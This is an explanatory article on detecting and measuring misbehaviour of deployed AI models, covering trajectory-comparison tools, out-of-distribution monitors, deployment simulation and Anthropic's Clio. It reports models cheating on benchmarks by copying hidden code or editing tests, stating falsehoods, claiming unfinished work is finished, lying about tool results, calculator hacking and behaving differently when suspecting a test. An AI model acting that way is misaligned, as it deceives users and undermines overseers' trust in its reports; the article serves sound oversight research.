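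When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, a stronger grader preferred that revision in 34% of the Gemini cases and 54% of the Qwen cases. These figures are approximate because human annotators often disagreed with the automated check of whether a problem in a real conversation had been fixed.

Users can be unhappy even when the model hasn't failed. In the same study, a model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The rest reflected personal preferences, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe.

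### Failures that users do not notice, or enjoy

Users often don't react when a model fails. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them, a number that is high partly because the study defined failure broadly. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were clearly visible, and the other 9% were mixed.

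One reason is that 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, so they could not include a written reaction to the model's answer. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Sheahan's graders also look for subtle changes in tone, so they should catch more than the clearly visible 12%. But they still need the user to write something after the mistake.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the study's design almost guaranteed this because no user saw the new answers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often today's users notice a mistake.

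Some problems only become clear outside the conversation. A user who finds an error the next day may never return to the chat to complain. *MonitrLLM* (2026) examined 194 conversations alongside users' notes on how things turned out, and identified failures in 45 of them. Most of these failures could be recognised only with the user's note.

Flattery is even harder to find this way. Users tend to like it, so a search for worsening moods would probably miss it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 people. In two, participants read a reply about a conflict they imagined being in, and in the third they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Participants rated flattering answers as higher in quality and trusted the AI more when it gave them. They also became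 more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from more than 500,000 real Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not reflect their own wishes, often with signs of regret. Users' reactions therefore seem to reveal this kind of harm mainly after the user has recognised it. This weakness also matters when a company uses ratings as a reward in training.

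A failure can also be too well hidden for users to notice. For example, someone who gets the right answer to a sum has no reason to suspect calculator hacking.

### Agents that behave differently from others

Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope, a tool that compares groups of trajectories without depending on users. The groups might be different models' attempts at the same tasks. Hodoscope looks for actions that are unusually common in one group, and people then decide whether those actions are a problem.

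The tool first splits each trajectory into separate actions, usually tool calls. A language model then describes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out file names and other project details. For example, opening part of a file in the web framework Django becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file". If the descriptions included those details, the tool might group actions by project instead of by what the agent was doing.

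An embedding model then turns each description into a vector, here a list of 3,072 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar vectors. Hodoscope uses these to place all the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. For each group g, it estimates how densely the group's actions fill the area around each point p and subtracts the average for the other groups:

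difference = density of group g at p − average density of the other groups at p

Suppose a model's density at some point on the map is 0.08, while two other models have densities of 0.01 and 0.03 there. The other two average 0.02, so the difference is 0.06. Hodoscope colours areas with a positive difference red, and a reviewer can click on individual points to read the original actions. It can also produce a reading list that favours actions from distinctive areas but spreads them across the map, so the reviewer doesn't have to read many examples of the same trick in a row.

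Zhong and colleagues tried this on three sets of benchmark runs, not on customers' traffic. One set came from Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The map showed that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, was unusually likely to look through the project's history. The benchmark's creators had left the original code there, and the model was copying it.

The researchers told the benchmark's maintainers, who removed the history and retested the models. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. All the scores are multiples of about 6.25 points, which suggests there were only 16 tasks. If so, the four smaller drops were two tasks each, which is weaker evidence of copying than MiniMax-M2.5's drop of five.

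The other two tests involved cheating that people already knew about. ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating. Hodoscope compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the normal versions, and revealed several ways of cheating, including editing the tests and adding code for special cases. On SWE-bench, Hodoscope found the git log trick in runs of the model iQuest-Coder-V1.

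To measure how much reading the tool saves, the researchers counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first clear example of cheating:

| Benchmark | Share of the group's actions that were clear cheating | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |

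Comparing groups helped most on ImpossibleBench, where it reduced the number of actions a reviewer had to read from about 62 to 4. On the other two benchmarks, it made almost no difference because the cheating already formed a dense cluster within its own group.

In each of the three investigations, the researchers spent less than 10 minutes reviewing and read at most 12 actions. Processing the 11,855 actions in the SWE-bench comparison cost about $35. The researchers had built the tool, and two of them had also helped create ImpossibleBench, so somebody with less experience might take longer to see why an action is suspicious.

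Hodoscope compares models' behaviour, so it misses cheating that every model does in the same way and equally often. It may also miss a terrible action that an agent takes only once, because a single action may not form a visible cluster. Many of the differences it does find are harmless, such as one model preferring a different way to debug code.

A provider could use the same method to compare a new model with its predecessor. But the two models may receive different kinds of tasks in real traffic, so some of the differences would come from the users. Replaying the same tasks through both models would avoid this.

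Comparing trajectories also seems to help automated graders detect reward hacking. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested graders on 517 artificial coding trajectories, 249 of them harmless. GPT-5.2's F1 score was 45% when it judged each trajectory alone and 63% when it saw several together. Graders did better when a larger share of the group was harmless, which is encouraging because most trajectories in real traffic are harmless.

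Another approach compares changes in a model's behaviour with the training data that may have caused them. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) represents behaviour changes on real users' prompts as vectors, does the same for individual training examples, and measures how closely the two sets of vectors match. Grouping the matches revealed changes in formatting and length, as well as a set of contaminated training examples, without anyone specifying what to look for. This could help a developer find both a new failure and its cause.

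### Conversations unlike the training data

Feng and colleagues tested whether a monitor would catch more failures if it also flagged out-of-distribution conversations, meaning those that differ from the monitor's training data.

Commercial safety models have been trained on so many failures that it is hard to find one that is definitely new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own classifiers on about 85,000 conversations, leaving out seven kinds of failure to use for testing. They tried several measures of unfamiliarity, and two worked well.

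One uses the classifier's activations. The researchers recorded the activations for safe training conversations, then calculated their average μ and a matrix Σ that describes how they vary and how they vary together. For a new conversation with activations a, the score is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

distance = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

For a single activation, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 has a distance of 3. If the standard deviation is 6, the distance is only 1. The full formula does this for thousands of activations at once and accounts for those that usually rise and fall together.

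The other score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For example, the perplexity is 4 if the model gives each token in the text a probability of one in four, and 50 if it gives each a probability of one in 50. The researchers trained a model to predict safe conversations, so a high perplexity suggests that a conversation is unlike the safe ones.

They then added the unfamiliarity score to the classifier's own score:

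combined score = classifier score + λ × unfamiliarity score

The number λ sets how much unfamiliarity counts. The researchers chose the largest value that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations. The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.

| Kind of failure | Classifier alone | With both unfamiliarity scores |
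|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall, including on familiar conversations, rose from 39% to 45% with Mahalanobis distance alone and to about 46% with both scores. For the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure, average recall rose from about 31% to 39% with both scores, so the monitor still missed most cases.

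The improvement is worthwhile because the addition takes little computation. With both scores, a monitor based on a model with 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as a classifier more than 20 times larger used on its own. But the method barely helped with deceptive tool use or insecure code. The researchers partly explain this by looking at individual tokens. A flattering answer contains many unusual words, which raise its perplexity, whereas a lie about a tool may take up one short sentence in an otherwise ordinary conversation, so averaging over the whole conversation hides it.

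Training on a wider range of failures is not a reliable alternative. The researchers trained classifiers on six of the seven extra kinds of failure and tested them on the one left out. They compared each classifier with a pool of classifiers trained on only one extra kind apiece. Training on the six kinds together improved detection of scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference for most kinds.

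Flagging conversations because they are unfamiliar can cause many false alarms, since they may be harmless. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%.

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, and 1% of them are in a language absent from the detector's training data. A detector using Mahalanobis distance would wrongly flag about 98,400 of those 100,000 conversations, almost as many as it would from the other 9.9 million. A new product feature or a popular new use for the model could have a similar effect.

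This is easy to correct once somebody notices it. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the data that defined normal traffic reduced the false alarm rate to 7.6% without reducing average recall. However, someone has to check that the new conversations are harmless, or the developer could teach the detector to ignore a failure.

### How much is left for people to read?

These methods need different kinds of data and are likely to miss different failures, so a provider would benefit from using more than one.

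| | Users' reactions | Comparing groups | Unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A later message from the user, and a strong grader | Trajectories from at least two comparable groups | Examples of normal, safe conversations, and a model to score new ones |
| What it finds best | Failures that frustrate or upset people | Repeated tricks that are concentrated in one group | Unusual requests and unusual wording |
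| What it tends to miss | Flattery and unnoticed errors | One-off actions, and habits shared by every group | Short lies and subtle faults in ordinary-looking text |
| What people still read | Summaries of grouped diagnoses (Sheahan gives no reading time) | At most 12 actions in each published case | Flagged conversations, including harmless new ones |

Hodoscope has the best evidence that it reduces how much people have to read, but a person still has to make every decision. Sheahan's method relies much more on a language model's judgement, which makes it easier to apply to millions of conversations. But if the grader misunderstands a conversation, a person who sees only the summary may not notice. An unfamiliarity detector does not explain what went wrong, so a grader would probably need to process its flags before anyone could read them at scale.

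The methods also differ in speed. A detector can score a conversation while it is happening, and could in principle do so without storing the text. Comparing groups requires a collection of stored trajectories. Searching for unhappy users works only after the model's behaviour has disappointed someone.

Once people have identified a new failure, they can describe it to a grader, which can then search the rest of the traffic for it. Zhong and colleagues tested this by adding six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope to the graders' instructions. The AUROC of the weakest grader, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 0.619 to 0.684, but that of GPT-5.4-mini, which was already good at the task, fell from 0.967 to 0.926. At a 5% false alarm rate, GPT-5.4-mini's recall dropped from 86% to 58%, perhaps because the examples narrowed its search too much to the particular tricks they showed. A provider that updates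 its list of known failures therefore needs to check that its graders can still find the old ones.

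## How often do deployed models misbehave, and can the rate be predicted?

A developer that can describe a failure to a grader can run the grader over a random sample of traffic and count the cases. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT over two weeks in March 2026. About 322 times in every 100,000 turns, the model stated something as fact when its chain of thought indicated that it was untrue. About 259 times it claimed to have finished work that it hadn't, about 247 times it presented uncertain information as certain, and about 207 times it misreported or invented the results of its tools.

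The researchers tracked nine kinds of unintended behaviour, whose rates add up to about 1,133 per 100,000 turns. Some turns may count under more than one kind, so at most about 1.1% of turns involved any of them. The four kinds above account for more than 90% of the total, so most of the recorded misbehaviour was the model misleading people about what it knew or had done. The study also tracked 11 kinds of harmful response, such as sexual content and harassment, whose rates add up to about another 312 per 100,000.

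All of these rates measure how often the graders flagged a behaviour. The researchers had checked their graders beforehand but did not adjust the rates for the graders' remaining mistakes, an adjustment that can be large for rare behaviours.

### From flags to real cases

The correction requires two numbers. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of real cases that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of harmless turns that it correctly leaves alone, so a specificity of 99.95% means 50 false alarms in every 100,000 harmless turns. Together they determine how many flags a developer will see:

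observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.95% flags 60 turns per 100,000. The true rate is (0.0006 + 0.9995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9995 − 1), or 0.0001 / 0.7995, which is about 12.5 per 100,000. About 50 of the 60 flags are false alarms, and the other 10 are 80% of the real cases.

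The answer depends heavily on the specificity. At 99.96%, the same 60 flags would mean 25 real cases, and at 99.94% they would mean none. To measure the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check roughly 190,000 harmless turns by hand.

Checking the flags takes much less work. If people find that one flag in six is real, the developer can multiply the 60 flags by one sixth and divide by the sensitivity of 0.8, which again gives 12.5. The developer doesn't need to know the specificity for this, but still has to estimate how many cases the grader misses.

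Checking flagged responses can also reveal that a grader has applied the rules incorrectly. On a set of difficult prompts about hate, GPT-5.5 scored 86.8%, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the lower score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

Chance adds further uncertainty. If a sample of 100,000 turns produces 60 flags, another sample of the same size could easily produce 45 or 75. After correcting for the grader's errors, that range becomes zero to about 31 real cases per 100,000. A sample of a million turns would narrow it to about 6 to 19 per 100,000, if the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly.

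### When the sample contains no cases

A behaviour's true rate can be above zero even if a sample contains no cases of it. If the behaviour occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent turns is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the true rate when no cases are found. The bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) graded about 100,000 responses from each of several models. If a behaviour never appeared in one model's responses, its rate under those conditions was probably below 3 per 100,000. If the grader catches only 80% of cases, that bound rises to 3.75 per 100,000.

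The rule of three works only for behaviours that the grader can recognise. For unknown ones, Williams and colleagues used a stricter calculation. They assumed that their search would find any new behaviour that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 turns, and they allowed for up to 10 new behaviours. This gave a detection limit of 2.86 per 100,000 turns. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times in the sample on average, and fewer than 10 times in only about one in 200 samples. The rule of three would have given a limit of about 0.4 per 100,000, but that limit holds only if somebody would notice a single case.

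### Forecasting a model's behaviour from old conversations

All of this measures a model that people are already using. A developer would rather know the rates before release, which is the aim of a method that Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
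3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Write a grader for each behaviour of interest, fix its instructions, and measure how often the behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The method replaces only one response per conversation. The researchers briefly tried simulating several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

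The method was tested on the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the others. The sample excludes business customers, Codex and conversations with attachments, among others, so the results describe ordinary chat much better than work with files or agents.

A GPT-5 grader looked for 20 behaviours in the last response of each conversation. Besides the four common ones, the unintended behaviours were:

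- calculator hacking
- claiming to work in the background
- claiming first-hand experience of the physical world
- asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task
- writing in the chain of thought that it is in an evaluation

The 11 kinds of harmful response were sexual content, sexual content involving minors, harassment, hate, extremism, graphic violence, unsafe help with self-harm, help with violent wrongdoing, help with non-violent wrongdoing, reinforcing delusions, and encouraging emotional dependence.

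The researchers preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, publicly recording the predictions and planned tests before seeing the results. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

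### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among kinds of harmful content whose real rate changed by at least half, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's suite of difficult prompts. Three of the suite's six errors involved extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the suite predicted no change. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of large changes.

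It was less reliable at predicting the exact rate. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 the forecast might be 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. The table gives rates per 100,000 turns for selected behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
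|---|---|---|---|
| Stating falsehoods as fact | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming unfinished work is finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

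Over all three launches, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

The main preregistered test asked whether the simulation could beat this assumption of unchanged rates. Each forecast received a score:

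score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of turns graded and K is the number of cases found. A lower score is better, and a forecast scores badly if the actual number of cases would be very unlikely at the forecast rate. For example, a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 gives about 12 cases of calculator hacking in 700,000 turns, whereas the actual rate gives about 246.

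The simulation did not pass. It scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation 66% of the time.

Three behaviours largely decided the result. The simulation gained a lot on lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. It lost slightly more than it had gained there on stating falsehoods as fact, and a smaller amount on calculator hacking.

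Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better when rates changed a lot, which is when predictions matter most. Its estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, but for only 3 of the other 9. However, a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, and selecting the ones that did guarantees that the old rates will look like poor predictions. The simulation's predictions of the direction of change are better evidence for the method, because assuming no change can't predict a direction.

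The second preregistered test compared the simulation with rates estimated from the difficult prompts. The simulation did better on 6 of 9 kinds of harmful content, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers do not count this as confirmation, because after seeing the results they found and corrected an error that had made the estimates from the difficult prompts look worse. Before the correction, the simulation had done better on 8 of 9.

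They also corrected a mistake in the main test. They had copied GPT-5.2's rate of stating falsehoods as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look less predictive than they were. Even with the mistake, the simulation had not passed the test (p = 0.20).

### Why did it miss calculator hacking?

When a user asks for a percentage, for example, a model that is calculator hacking types the calculation into its browser tool and presents the answer as something it looked up. The answer may well be correct, but the model has misled the user about its source.

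Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which did it more often than any model in the study did anything else on the list of unintended behaviours. Simulation would have revealed it in time, since the researchers' automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 responses found it without anyone describing it beforehand. This is encouraging, but it is one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

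The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, down from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but the actual rate more than tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought that the problem had nearly gone away.

A simulation can predict the wrong rate because users ask the new model for different things than they asked the old one, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations. Any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the environment, since the model and the conversations were the same.

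The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was the software they used to generate responses, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this, but the published ChatGPT forecasts predate the fix.

This is better news than if users had been the cause, because a developer can improve its software but can't know what people will ask next month. Users' requests do still change, so the researchers think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations, rather than those from the old model's whole time in use.

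### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent is much harder to simulate than a chatbot, because its next step depends on what its tools return. It may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model invent the tools' replies. They gave it four things to make the replies realistic:

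- the original trajectory, so that the same call would get the same result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

They then showed GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is close to chance. The team had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator's and the judge's instructions, and a different judge might detect other clues.

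The researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 doing coding tasks it had already done for employees. The simulated rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones to roughly within the margin of error. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not yet released, would misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

### Can outsiders do this with public conversations?

Researchers outside the company don't have its logs, but they could replay public conversations. The obvious source is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published.

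Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts based on these replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat can therefore separate common failures from rare ones, but it only weakly predicts whether a new model is better than the last.

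For ordinary chat, the age of the conversations used to make a forecast matters less than one might expect. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1's calculator hacking occurred at a similar rate on WildChat and in real use, even though the WildChat conversations predate the behaviour. But for the six behaviours they considered most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, forecast errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since 95% of all the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Still, WildChat consists mostly of very short chats, and about 3% of the sample contain only a greeting.

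Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for unintended behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for hidden uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Researchers can use public conversations, unlike private logs, to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to classify each response as misaligned or not. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked the models in the same order in 53 of 55 pairs.

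This could mean that everyday failures are a good predictor of how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday failures. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. Another grader, o3, gave almost the same ranking, but it is also an OpenAI model.

### Why published rates are hard to compare

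Published figures for how often AI models misbehave range from almost never to most of the time. The table converts several of them to rates per 100,000.

| What the researchers counted | Rate per 100,000 | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate alerts about coding agents, OpenAI's March 2026 monitor | At most 10 | Conversations between employees and agents |
| Serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) | 63 | Simulated responses to employees' coding tasks |
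| Harassment by GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues | 63 | Turns in ChatGPT |
| Harassment by GPT-5.4, OpenAI's difficult prompts | 21,000 | Prompts chosen because they cause failures |
| Any failure, Potts and Sudhof | 62,557 | ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 |

The two harassment figures are for the same model, but one is more than 300 times the other because OpenAI chose the difficult prompts to make models fail. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 documentation that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic.

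Definitions differ just as much. Potts and Sudhof counted any way a conversation went wrong, while a serious case in OpenAI's coding tasks is something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Less serious misbehaviour was far more common in the same tasks. The monitor flagged 13.62% of Astra's responses at the two lowest levels of severity, which include overstating how well the work had gone.

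The rate also depends on whether it is measured per step, turn, conversation or trajectory. If a model states falsehoods as fact in 322 of every 100,000 turns (0.322%), and the turns are independent, about 3.2% of ten-turn conversations will contain at least one case. A company could truthfully report either figure. An agent's trajectory may include hundreds of steps, so the rate per trajectory will usually be higher than the rate per step.

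Even figures from the same company may not be comparable over time. In its documentation for Astra, OpenAI says that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers should generally not compare new scores with those in older documents. It has also expanded its coding monitor from 6 categories to 11, which could raise the number of flags without any change in the models' behaviour.

Comparisons between models are safest within one study that uses the same graders throughout. Williams and colleagues measured harassment at 32.0 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5, 70.4 for GPT-5.1, 56.0 for GPT-5.2 and 63.4 for GPT-5.4. The rates for hate, in the same order, were 11.4, 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0. This suggests that newer models do not always behave better, at least on harassment and hate.

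### Telling a real change from noise

Detecting a change in the rate of a rare behaviour requires very large samples. If a behaviour occurs in 35 of every 100,000 turns and a new model makes it 50% more common, a developer needs about 224,000 turns from each of the old and new models to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. For a behaviour that occurs 3.7 times per 100,000 turns, as unsafe help with self-harm did in GPT-5.4, the developer needs about 2.1 million turns from each.

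Some of the changes in the forecasting study may therefore be due to chance. The rate of help with self-harm fell from about 5.0 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2 to 3.7 in GPT-5.4, but the samples contained only about 10 cases from the first model and 26 from the second, so chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

Tracking many behaviours also raises the risk of false alarms. If a developer tests 20 independent behaviours at the 5% level and none has really changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. A simple remedy is to test each behaviour at the 0.25% level (5% divided by 20), although detecting real changes then requires even larger samples.

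Real traffic also varies more than these calculations assume. For the typical behaviour in the study, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest shifts came with new models. Users' habits change, and OpenAI sometimes adjusts a model's instructions after release. Comparing the week before a launch with the week after could therefore mislead a developer, however many turns it counts.

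A count of failures can miss some changes in a model's behaviour. Garcia-Lorite and Merino run the same prompt many times and compare the full range of answers. One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's share under one model and its share under the other. If a model approves a loan 70% of the time and its successor 60% of the time, with refusals making up the rest, the distance is 0.1. Even two samples from the same model will rarely match exactly, so the researchers repeatedly redraw answers at random from their samples to see how much the distance varies by chance.

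Giving two models the same tasks removes differences in what users ask. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks through both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged 73 of Sol's responses as serious misbehaviour and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. If the models were equally likely to misbehave, a split this uneven would happen by chance far less than once in a thousand comparisons. But because there were so few flags, the true fall in flags could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%.

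The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such behaviour is about one in 18,000 tasks, provided the monitor would have recognised it.

Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. Its chain of thought showed signs of this in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original trajectories. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model showed such signs, and the fall was slightly larger, at about 57%. Suspicion of a test is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, unless Astra suspected one without writing it down.

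A bigger sample would not correct the comparison if the monitor misses a larger share of one model's serious cases, which is possible here because Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's. Ignoring false alarms, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 37% of Astra's, both models would have had about 91 real cases and there would have been no improvement. Astra's better results in tests that scored its actions make so large a gap unlikely, but a smaller one could still explain part of the fall. To rule that out, OpenAI would need to measure the monitor's recall separately for each model.

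## Can conversations be analysed without staff reading them?

To count how often a model misbehaves, a person or a program has to read conversations that users may consider private. Providers mostly leave this to language models and show staff only the results. One of the best-documented systems for doing this is Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024 and later renamed Anthropic Insights. Outside researchers have attacked a copy of it, so there is some independent evidence of how well its protections work.

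### One conversation's route through Clio

Suppose a baker called Maria Lindqvist tells Claude that her husband is in hospital after a stroke. She names her landlord and asks for help writing a request to postpone the rent on her shop.

Clio first has a small model (originally Claude 3 Haiku) read the whole conversation and answer set questions about attributes that Anthropic calls facets, such as the user's request and the language used. The first of Clio's four privacy layers is an instruction to leave out names, places, contact details and other identifying information. The model might write that the user wanted help asking a landlord to postpone rent because of a spouse's illness.

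An embedding model turns this summary into a vector of 768 numbers, much as Hodoscope does with descriptions of agents' actions. Clio then sorts the vectors into clusters, or groups of similar conversations, using a method called k-means. The method starts with k centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the clusters settle. This reduces the total:

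total = Σ (distance from each vector to its cluster's centre)²

Maria's conversation would probably be grouped with others about late rent. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

Clio's second privacy layer discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. It counts accounts as well because one person might have dozens of conversations about the same private problem.

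A larger model (originally Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then writes a short title and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, so it can describe what makes the cluster different. The third layer is another instruction to leave out private information. Maria's cluster might get the title "Write letters to landlords about late rent".

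In the fourth layer, a model checks the finished descriptions and removes any that contain private information. It scores each description from 1, for text that could identify an individual, to 5, for text with no identifying details. A score of 3, which is acceptable, means that the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Anthropic also treats details as private if they could identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 employees.

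One run can produce thousands of clusters, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for batches of about 40 clusters, merges duplicates and assigns each cluster to the category that fits best. The cluster of letters about rent might go under "Help with housing problems", which might in turn go under "Write personal and business correspondence". An analyst can browse these categories or view the clusters on a map, but cannot open Maria's conversation.

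### Anthropic's tests in 2024

The published accuracy figures date from 2024 and apply to the models used then. Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 known categories such as financial planning. Clio grouped the conversations into clusters and matched each cluster to a category. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

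Clio was 84% accurate on a similar set of invented conversations about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs. Anthropic thinks accuracy fell partly because Claude was evasive about these topics, which also made the conversations less realistic. The lower accuracy matters for monitoring because safety teams most want to find harmful conversations.

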